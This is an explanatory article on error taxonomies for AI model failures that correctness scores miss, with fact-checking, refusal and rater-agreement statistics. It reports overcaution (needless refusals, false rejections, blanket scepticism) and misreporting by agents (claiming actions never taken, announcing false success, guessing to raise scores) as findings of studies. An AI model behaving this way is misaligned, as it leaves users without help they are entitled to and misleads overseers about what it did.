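# Error taxonomies for AI model failures that correctness scores miss

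## What a correctness score records and what it leaves out

An error taxonomy is a defined set of categories for failures, with rules for assigning cases to them. Engineers and psychologists developed taxonomies of human error, for settings such as nuclear plants and aircraft cockpits, long before anyone needed them for language models. People who test AI models now build them too, because evaluators usually report an outcome metric, which is a score computed only from whether the final result was right or the task was complete. Accuracy and pass rate are examples. A reader can learn from a score of 90% how many failures there were, but not what kind they were.

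People who sort failures into kinds have to look at more than the final result. They usually read the transcript, which is the full record of a model's run, including its messages, visible reasoning, tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a search engine or a database) and their results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with an agent (a model that acts through tools) that books flights. The transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

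A rater is a person or model that assigns categories to cases, and a language model in this role is called a model judge. Raters work from a codebook, which contains the written definitions, examples and boundary rules for the categories. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, gives its model judge a typical boundary rule. The judge must pick one label, point to the passage that decided it, and answer "N/A" only where the question cannot arise for that transcript: "'N/A' is not a place to put a hard case". Without such a rule, two raters could follow their instructions and still label the same hard transcript differently.

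A symptom is what an observer can see went wrong, and a cause is what somebody infers to have produced it. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel called these the phenotype and the genotype. A wrong answer on a reasoning test is a symptom. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may come from bad formatting, a miscalculation or a mistake in the test itself rather than from weak reasoning. The paper's taxonomy has 17 categories, drawn from the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, and it mixes symptoms with causes. A rater can assign "Missing Required Element" by checking what the answer lacks, but has to guess what the model misunderstood to assign "Specification Misinterpretation". Sometimes the model is not at fault in any useful sense. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the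 airline's policy, which got the customer a better result than the expected answer did.

### Three fact-checkers with the same score

In an invented example, three AI fact-checkers, A, B and C, judge the same 1,000 claims, half of them true and half false. Each judges 900 correctly and scores 90%.

A's 100 errors are all false rejections, in which it judges true claims to be false or not credible. B makes the opposite mistake and accepts 100 false claims. C never calls a true claim false, but it withholds judgement on 100 true claims and asks for a source. If those claims are so well established that any encyclopedia confirms them, C's error is a needless source demand, which means withholding an answer or assent until someone supplies a source that the task does not call for.

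All three could instead face a different workload of 10,000 claims, of which 9,500 are true and 500 are false. If their error rates stay the same, A still rejects one true claim in five, B still accepts one false claim in five, and C still stalls on one true claim in five.

| Fact-checker | What it gets wrong | Failures in 1,000 claims, half true | Score | Failures in 10,000 claims, 95% true | Score |
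|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rejects true claims | 100 | 90% | 1,900 | 81% |
| B | Accepts false claims | 100 | 90% | 100 | 99% |
| C | Withholds judgement on true claims | 100 | 90% | 1,900 | 81% |

The checkers are the same, and only the mix of claims has changed. Someone choosing between them based on the 90% alone could not have predicted this, but knowing their error rates on true claims and on false claims would have been enough.

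A's rejections also become much less reliable as warnings. In the test, 500 of its 600 rejections were of false claims. In the new workload, 500 of 2,400 are, or about 21%. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot errors in medical physics calculations, gives a formula for this share. If π is the share of items that are wrong, s the share of wrong items the checker rejects and f the share of correct items it rejects, then the share of rejections that are right is πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]. For A, π is 0.05, s is 1 and f is 0.2, which gives the same 21%. At the 1% error share for which *MedPhysBench* reports its results, about one in twenty of A's rejections would be right. The formula assumes that s and f are the same in the new setting as in the test. Half the items in *MedPhysBench* contain a planted error, and most of the planted errors are large. Real errors could well be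 subtler, which would lower s.

Is a diet of 95% true claims realistic? For ordinary news reading it is roughly right. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, put misinformation at about 5% of what people in the United States and Europe consume, though they count by source: an item is misinformation if it comes from an outlet known for unreliable news, whether or not that item is false. In their simulation, people start out accepting 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. Getting them to accept no misinformation at all improved the overall balance about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by a single percentage point. (A hand calculation from the same starting figures gives 1.6 points, which hardly changes the moral.)

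A fact-checking desk would see a different mix, since people send it claims they already doubt. The mix varies even between standard test sets. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a study of systems that check claims against a document, draws on 11 datasets. One has 41 supported claims and 4 unsupported, while another has 7 supported and 38 unsupported. B would be by far the worst of the three on the second mix.

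A count of failures also doesn't measure harm. *Jev-as-a-Judge* treats the two errors as unequal because refusing to confirm a supported claim leads to a retry or a hedge, while confirming an unsupported one presents a fabrication to the user as verified. In the invented workload, A fails 19 times as often as B, so B does more harm only if accepting one false claim is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That might hold for drug doses, but it seems unlikely for most questions people ask a chatbot. A is also realistic, since GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 95.3% of clean financial statements in *FinVerBench* (2026).

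With separate error rates, an evaluator can tell A from B without reading any transcripts. A and C both fail on a fifth of the true claims, so they look identical unless the evaluator records "withheld" as its own answer. The difference matters to users because A's user goes away believing something false, while C's user can paste in a link and carry on.

### Right answers from faulty runs

All the failures in that example at least lowered the checker's score. Other failures don't lower the score, because a model can reach the right answer by a faulty process. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a generator of reasoning problems that mix logic and arithmetic, describes one case. A model had to calculate an intermediate value and got 26047 instead of 25913. A later step took the smaller of −69 and a quantity computed from that value. The quantity was over two million either way, so the model still correctly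 answered −69. Its answer accuracy was 1, but its process accuracy, which gives credit for correct steps, was 0.6.

Errors in intermediate steps matter more for agents, because the steps are actions. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, study what they call corrupt success, in which an agent reaches the correct end state but breaks rules on the way. They ran three models on τ-bench, a test in which the model serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. A success counted as corrupt if the run violated any of six requirements, for instance by inventing a policy or claiming an action the agent never took. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of successes were corrupt. In the shop setting, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary measure (68% vs. 61%) but lower once corrupt successes were excluded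 (16% vs. 27%).

Those figures have limitations. GPT-5 was the judge, but it was also one of the three models under test and came out best. The researchers read all 131 runs that the judge had flagged in the airline setting and upheld about 94% of them, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many corrupt runs the judge missed. They also acknowledge that their rule disqualifies a run for any violation, however small. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which looked for broken rules in runs with perfect scores on τ², the successor of τ-bench, shows how much this can matter. Of the 723 instances it reports for a Claude model, 449 consisted of sending the user a text and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbade but a customer probably wouldn't mind.

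*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false success, the reverse of corrupt success, in which an agent reports that it has done a task when it has not. A check of the final state correctly records the failure, but someone reading the transcript may miss it. Model judges in the study were systematically misled by the agent's confident closing words. Transcripts therefore do not simply replace outcome checks. An evaluator who had only the flight-booking agent's cheerful last message would be less able to tell whether the flight was booked than one who had only the database.

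Estimates of how often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three small models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the range was 44% to 63%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), however, found that correct answers with an invalid process were extremely rare on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, which have so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom produces the right one. This mismatch was frequent when a model had to choose the better of two responses, a task where random guessing is right half the time.

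The two studies used different models and different problems, which may explain part of the gap, but their different definitions of flawed reasoning probably explain more. The small-model study called reasoning flawed when it scored below 0.8 on a scale of reasoning quality. A solution with one clumsy step might score below 0.8 and still count as valid to a judge comparing it with a reference solution. Researchers need a codebook that defines what counts as a flaw before they can measure how common flawed reasoning is.

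Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success that came from a shortcut may not survive a small change in the surroundings. They are answering some evaluators' objection that how an agent succeeded doesn't matter as long as it got the job done, which they say confuses a test with real use. Their answer seems right for tests whose purpose is prediction, which is most of them, but it has less force for a one-off job whose result somebody can check in full. Kirgis and colleagues also note that failures differ as much as successes do. A coding agent that fails because of a syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project's saved work both score zero.

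### Agreement between raters

Categories are of little use if two raters put the same case in different ones. The simplest check is to have both rate the same cases and count how often they agree, but raw agreement flatters them when one category is very common. If 95% of transcripts are free of some failure, two raters who write "free" every time without reading agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa is the standard correction:

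kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned yes and no at random while keeping their own overall proportions of the two. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Two invented tables show what the correction does. In each, two raters read 100 transcripts and answer "Did the model respond without needlessly demanding a source?"

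| Answers | Needless demands rare | Needless demands common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 80 | 42 |
| Only rater 1 says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only rater 2 says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Both raters say no | 4 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 78.88% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

When needless demands are rare, each rater says yes 88 times and no 12 times. They would agree by chance in 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.7888 of the cases, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888), or about 0.24. When needless demands are common, each rater says yes 50 times and no 50 times. Chance agreement is then 0.5, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

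The low figure is a reason for concern in an error taxonomy because the study is usually about the rare category. At least one rater saw a needless source demand in 20 of the 100 transcripts, but both saw it in only 4. The 84% agreement comes almost entirely from the 80 transcripts in which neither rater saw one. A researcher who reported how often the failure occurs would be reporting mostly one rater's opinion.

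Statisticians have long argued over whether kappa overdoes this. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through similar pairs, including two tables with 85% raw agreement and kappas of 0.70 and 0.32, and treat the drop as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that raters may agree on the common category because they correctly see that most cases belong there, and kappa gives no credit for this. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which is 0.72 and 0.82 for their two tables. But the higher value is for the lopsided table, in which the raters share only 5 of the 20 cases that either of them put in the rare category, so the B-statistic is little help to somebody studying that category. Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein had earlier proposed reporting agreement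 separately for each answer, which suits error taxonomies better. For the invented table with rare demands, this gives 91% for yes and 33% for no.

### Where the categories come from

Evaluators who agree that correctness scores leave things out still disagree about where error categories should come from. Some think it is enough to divide outcome scores more finely, as evaluators already do when they report separate error rates for true and false claims. Others want to derive the categories from a theory of error, and they draw on human reliability analysis, an engineering field that classifies human errors in systems such as nuclear plants and estimates how likely they are. A third group starts with the transcripts and uses open coding, which means labelling passages in their own words before fixing any categories, and then builds the codebook from those labels. The groups also disagree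 about whether a category should name what happened or why it happened, whether different raters will assign the same category to the same case, and whether error taxonomies have changed the conclusions people draw from AI evaluations.

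## Rejecting true claims and demanding needless sources

One of the three invented fact-checkers rejected true claims, and another asked for unnecessary sources for them. Real models also reject true claims, and researchers have measured how often. There is much less evidence on needless demands for sources.

False rejection differs from an ordinary factual error because the model is given the fact and rejects it, rather than having to supply it. Its decision depends on what it knows, but may also depend on what kind of journalism the text seems to be or whether the event happened after the model's training.

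### True celebrity news that models call fake

In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) tested whether models judge true celebrity news more harshly than other true news. The articles came from GossipCop, the entertainment portion of a public collection of news stories labelled real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 sorted them by genre, yielding 1,421 real entertainment stories and 379 real hard-news stories. Its labels matched the consensus of two human coders on 93% of a sample of 400. Some of the hard news also concerned celebrities, such as a toxicology report on the musician Prince, but it covered public affairs in a more sober tone. Four models then labelled each article "real" or "fake" and gave a one-sentence reason, using only the article's text, without web search or information about the publisher.

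| Model | True entertainment news called fake | True hard news called fake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The gaps for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 are much too large to be due to chance, but the two models often rejected different stories. Of the 411 true entertainment stories that at least one of them called fake, only 135 were called fake by both.

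This comparison contains only real articles, so a model that called everything real would have scored perfectly. The low figures for Claude and Gemini therefore don't show that they judge articles well. Lai also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 347 fake entertainment stories, and it identified only 51.3% of them as fake. It rejected about one true story in six and accepted almost half of the fake ones, so neither "too sceptical" nor "too gullible" alone describes it.

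It seems fair for the two models to doubt gossip more than court reporting in a test without search, since gossip is less reliable and they can't check it. Lai's figures don't rule this out. But a platform that used GPT-5.2 without search as a filter would still reject a fifth of the true entertainment news.

Lai next tested whether writing style caused the rejections. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 50 of the true entertainment stories as sober hard news, and all four models judged both versions. If style were the main problem, rejections should have fallen. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected five of the originals and five of the rewrites, with three verdicts changing in each direction. GPT-5.2 went from 11 rejections to 16. However, the rewrites were about 40% shorter and kept only about half of the names in the originals, so they may have lost details that made the stories believable. The result is evidence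 against style as the whole explanation, but it provides little evidence of how much style contributes.

Changing the instructions helped one model. When Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, it accepted 77 of the 155 true stories it had rejected under a neutral prompt. It caught 53.9% of the fakes, a change within the range of chance. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 corrected only 3 of its 33 errors and rejected 7 stories it had previously judged correctly.

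Even the DeepSeek figure probably overstates the effect of the new prompt. The model had originally rejected 249 true stories, but 94 of them changed to "real" when Lai ran the same neutral prompt again. The 155 are the ones that stayed "fake". Some of those would presumably have changed on a third neutral run, so the new instruction probably didn't cause all 77 corrections.

One analyst read 85 of the false rejections and sorted them by the reason stated in the model's output. In 29 cases the model treated a claim about somebody's private life as impossible to verify, which Lai calls "private-life unverifiability". In 21 it treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable ("genre-level distrust"). Six cases showed both patterns and 29 showed neither clearly. The 85 were a convenience sample, so these proportions don't estimate how common each reason is.

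The rejections in the private-life cases resemble demands for sources. Lai allowed only "real" or "fake" as answers. If a third answer had let models request evidence, such as a court filing or a publicist's statement, some of these rejections might have been requests instead.

### Claims about events after the training data ends

Models also reject true claims about events after their training cutoff, the date when their training data ends. Such a claim can look false only because it contradicts what the model has learned.

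On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes two of the answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen". Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and suggested that any such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

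*Wired* blamed the training cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed, because when they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. That seems right, but much more coverage was available by 5 January, so the two tests don't completely isolate the decision to search. Perplexity's spokesperson explained its answer differently, saying that its system had flagged the question itself as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it.

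Anthropic had tried to prevent a milder version of this in 2024 through Claude's system prompt, the text that the developer places before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the version of 9 September 2024 added a line, absent from the July version, about purported events after Claude's cutoff: "Claude never claims they are unverified or rumors". Claude was only to inform the user of its cutoff date. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, suggest that Claude had been giving confusing answers about recent news and that users who didn't know about the cutoff may have been misled. This is a guess, and the line itself shows only that Anthropic thought the behaviour worth preventing, not how often it occurred.

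Later prompts refined the instruction. In October 2024 Anthropic told Claude Haiku 3.5 not to imply that such events were inaccurate or merely alleged, because it can't know either way. By April 2026 Anthropic was telling Claude Opus 4.7 neither to agree with nor to deny claims about later events, and to recommend turning on web search. (According to a later version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text for current models applies to some chats with search turned off.) For one event, Anthropic supplied the facts. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt about US export controls, which had led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models that June. The passage instructs Claude to confirm the suspension if asked, and to check for newer information when it can search.

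A model can respond to an unfamiliar claim in at least four ways, and a codebook has to distinguish them. The examples in the table are responses to the Maduro question. ChatGPT's denial is real, and the other examples are invented.

| Response | Example | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Denying | "That didn't happen" | The model has good evidence that the claim is false |
| Declining | "This is after my training data ends, so I can't tell" | The model can't search and doesn't know |
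| Searching | The model looks up the news and then answers | The model can search and the facts may have changed |
| Asking for a source | "Can you send me a report about this?" | The model can't look it up, and the task depends on whether it is true |

As with the invented fact-checkers, an evaluator who scores only correctness gives the same zero to a denial, a refusal and a request for a source.

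Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which each model's answers suddenly got worse. Of the questions about events after each model's last such date, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded 99%, Claude Sonnet 4 95%, Grok 4 77% and Gemma 3-4B, a small model, only 13%. The prompt told models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversation.

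Refusing was usually the right choice for these questions about events after a model's cutoff. One Mistral model refused nearly every question about 2025, and its 15 attempts were all wrong. A version that another developer had trained further scored zero on 81.4% of 252 questions from after its cutoff. But Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 28.7% of questions about events before February 2023, and 46.8% of those between then and December 2024, although Anthropic gives its cutoff as January 2025. Those refusals may have been needless, but many of the questions concern minor news, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died, and the model may not have known the answers. An evaluator can't tell from the refusal rate whether it did.

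Pęzik and colleagues also describe how scoring can miss a false denial. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. If someone asks for the date of his death, a model with older training data may answer that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025". A model judge with outdated training data could give this answer a high score.

### Accepting false premises and correcting beliefs

A model that never doubted its users would avoid these mistakes but make others. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC news stories over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from six regional services and mostly concerned the previous day's news. The best four chatbots got more than 90% right, though scores dropped by about 16 points in a one-day trial without answer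 options.

More than 70% of the errors came from finding no relevant source or finding the wrong one. In another 8.2%, the chatbot found evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, which accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors. Search therefore reduces false rejections but doesn't eliminate them, because a model can still reject the evidence it finds.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested four of the chatbots on 100 questions about US and Canadian news, each with one detail altered to create a false premise. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, had been started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but attributed it to another organisation. Accuracy fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.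 GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%.

Those acceptance rates are the share of questions in which the chatbot did not flag the false premise, which is a broad definition of acceptance. Grok 4 flagged only 59% of the false premises but got 70% of the questions right, so it sometimes reached the right answer without flagging anything. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and got 46% right. The altered questions had an extra option, "Insufficient information to answer", which the researchers counted as correct. A model that always chose it would have scored 100% here, but the same habit would have been a failure on ordinary questions, where the information was available.

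Noticing a false premise also doesn't help the user much if the model buries the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave models false statements inside requests for search terms or academic papers, then had 300 people rate the statements before and after reading a reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations, not hedged corrections, reliably moved people towards the truth. Even after an explicit refutation, fewer than half of these speakers' ratings called the false statement inaccurate. For Chinese speakers, affirmation followed by a hedged correction worked best.

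Sometimes, however, a model errs by correcting the user. If someone is dictating notes to record what they believed last week, including what turned out to be wrong, the model should record those beliefs whether or not they are true. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested a simple version of this task with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is always yes. They used 1,000 statements, half of them false, from KaBLE, a test that Suzgun and colleagues introduced in 2025. That earlier study had already found that models often fail to acknowledge a belief when it is false.

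Ten models were 48.3% accurate on false statements across four ways of stating a belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain". Accuracy rose to 80.7% when Nguyen and Salim forbade fact-checking and fell to 37.2% when they required it. The gap between true and false statements also varied widely with the phrasing. With "I vaguely remember", models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true statements than on false ones, but with "I seriously doubt" they were 14 points less accurate on true statements. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, models were right on 25.1% of false statements when they checked the facts and 75.8% when they didn't.

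So the models can do the task, but they often answer whether X is true when the user asked something else. The evidence is limited because yes is always the right answer, so an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would also raise the score. The question is also odd, and few users would ask it in those words. Still, the drop in score when models were required to fact-check is hard to dismiss, because that instruction would improve many other tasks but made this one worse.

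### Why "be more sceptical" trades one failure for another

Suppose a model judges claims only by how plausible they sound, and rejects those below some threshold. Some true claims sound less plausible than some false ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Telling the model to be more sceptical raises the threshold, so it rejects more false claims but also more true ones. To reject more false claims and fewer true ones, the model has to get better at telling them apart, for example by looking something up.

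Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of true and false claims. In the invented workload, 95% of claims were true. If an instruction made a model reject one more of every hundred true claims, the model would also have to reject 19 more of every hundred false claims to keep the total number of errors the same.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how selective such instructions are. They showed models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and asked for a single figure. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its estimate with either valid or impossible statistics. In one impossible case, it reported a 95% confidence interval (the range of uncertainty around an estimate) only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when a sample that size gives an interval of roughly 4 points.

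The researchers measured trust by where the model's answer fell on a scale from the other sources' average (0) to the disagreeing source's estimate (1). Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones, so it trusted both almost equally. A general instruction to think critically hardly changed most models' scores. Pradhan and Goley then tried telling models to verify that the statistics were consistent, and giving them a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The table shows how much trust changed.

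| Model | Told to verify: impossible statistics | Told to verify: valid statistics | Checklist: impossible statistics | Checklist: valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
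| Qwen 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |

When told to verify, every model lowered its trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones, and Sonnet lowered it slightly more for the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That description fits most of the table but is too strong for Opus, whose trust in the impossible statistics fell almost five times as far as its trust in the valid ones. The checklist made GPT-5.4 more selective too. But such a checklist requires somebody to know in advance what is wrong, which is usually what they want the model to find out.

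*Pushback in a Haystack* found a similar trade-off with a much cruder intervention. When the researchers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute", models challenged false statements more often, but some of the increase came with more challenges to true statements.

This trade-off isn't inevitable. Lai's entertainment prompt made DeepSeek-V3.2 accept more true stories without catching fewer fakes, though the benefit was smaller than it first appears. The prompt directed the model to the article's specific claims instead of asking for more or less doubt in general. But GPT-5.2 hardly improved with the same prompt. In a small trial, a plain reminder that celebrity news is often verifiable corrected 2 of GPT-5.2's false rejections and produced 8 new ones. A developer who uses instructions to adjust a model's scepticism therefore has to measure both kinds of error again for each model.

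### When a request for a source is needless

None of these studies directly counts needless demands for sources. The closest evidence is a side experiment by Pradhan and Goley, who gave models one claim at a time and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every valid claim they saw. They could also find real flaws, since they usually identified the impossible confidence interval. Criticising a valid claim resembles making a needless demand because the model withholds approval from something sound. However, this is weak evidence about ordinary conversation, because the researchers had asked for criticism and a criticism is not necessarily a request for a source.

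The other studies come close to measuring needless demands for sources. Pęzik and colleagues counted refusals, but their models were answering questions, so users made no claims for which the models could demand sources. In Lai's study, users did in effect make claims, but the models couldn't ask for anything.

Many requests for sources are sensible. A model should request evidence when someone wants help writing a newspaper article that accuses a named official of taking bribes, or when medical advice includes an obscure dosage figure. It doesn't need a source to accept that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, or to correct the spelling in a paragraph about Maduro's capture, since the spelling doesn't depend on whether the capture happened.

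Whether a request is needless can also depend on the model's tools. In September 2024 Anthropic told Claude that it could not open links and should ask users to paste in the relevant text, which was reasonable because the model had no other way to see the page. By April 2026 the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 included an instruction to use an available tool before asking the user. A rater who saw only the reply, without the task or the list of available tools, therefore could not tell whether "Please paste the article" was justified or needless.

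## The case for outcome scores, divided more finely

An evaluator needs context to judge whether a request for a source was needless, but little more than an answer key to count wrong answers. People who favour outcome scores want to learn all they can from the key before anyone judges transcripts.

Outcome scoring is cheap. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked four systems 1,000 factual questions, three times each. Three of the systems were commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. A panel of three model judges graded the attempted answers, and the whole study cost less than $900. The judges agreed unanimously 98.9% of the time. *PhantomBench* (2026) leaves even less room for disagreement because its questions concern concepts that don't exist, so a model that supplies any information about them has made an error by definition. Since every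 model faces the same questions and answer key, evaluators can compare models without worrying that someone read one model's transcripts more generously.

The best argument for this view is that many failures are hidden only because evaluators combine all the results into one number. Fact-checkers A and B had the same score, but two error rates were enough to tell them apart, and nobody had to guess why A rejected true claims. An evaluator who has kept the result for each question can often divide the score this way without running the test again.

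### Error rates for kinds of claim

The simplest division gives each kind of claim its own rate:

False-rejection rate = true claims rejected / all true claims

False-acceptance rate = false claims accepted / all false claims

The same pair works for refusals. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started from questions that models could answer from a supplied text, then altered the question or the text so that many no longer had a reliable answer. GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. It would have scored very well on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. The two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so when one was lower, the other was usually higher.

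An evaluator can also calculate any of these rates for a subgroup:

False-rejection rate in group g = true claims in g rejected / all true claims in g

Lai measured the gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates, and found that two models tend to judge true entertainment news false. Subgroups also matter for ordinary accuracy. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Models from three laboratories led across the six domains, so the overall winner was not the best choice in every domain.

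### Correct, wrong and withheld

Three-way grading separates wrong answers from withheld ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presented a test of short factual questions that grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on the test's 4,326 questions.

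| Model | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. It also gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers.

The same four researchers had argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) that accuracy scores help to cause this behaviour. "I don't know" always earns zero, while a guess might be right, so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses. They examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score it below an answer containing factual errors. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so the incentive is real, but a review of scoring rules can't show how many wrong answers it accounts for.

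Jackson and colleagues combine the three grades (plus a fourth, for partly correct answers) into two measures:

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + withheld)

Net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. In the table, an asterisk marks figures calculated by hand from the published ones.

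| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | −10* |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49%* | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6* |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a better net score. However, a model that refused to answer every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

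Scores have risen a lot since then. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set without the questions that had become too easy, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is more than half of the questions it failed to get right, so even the leader on both measures still tends to answer rather than decline when it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions, came third at 8%, so a low hallucination rate means little without the accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes both in the company's main index of model ability, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

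### Weighting errors by their cost

The net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right one is good. A more general version lets the evaluator choose the penalty, k:

Score = share correct − k × share wrong

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the penalty for a wrong answer is k, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average and withholding scores 0. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Ordinary accuracy has no penalty (k = 0), so any guess is worth making.

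The choice of k hardly matters for the two OpenAI models. A hand calculation from their SimpleQA results puts o4-mini ahead only if k is below about 0.08. The penalty for a wrong answer would then be less than a twelfth of the credit for a right one, and it is hard to think of a use for which so small a penalty would be appropriate.

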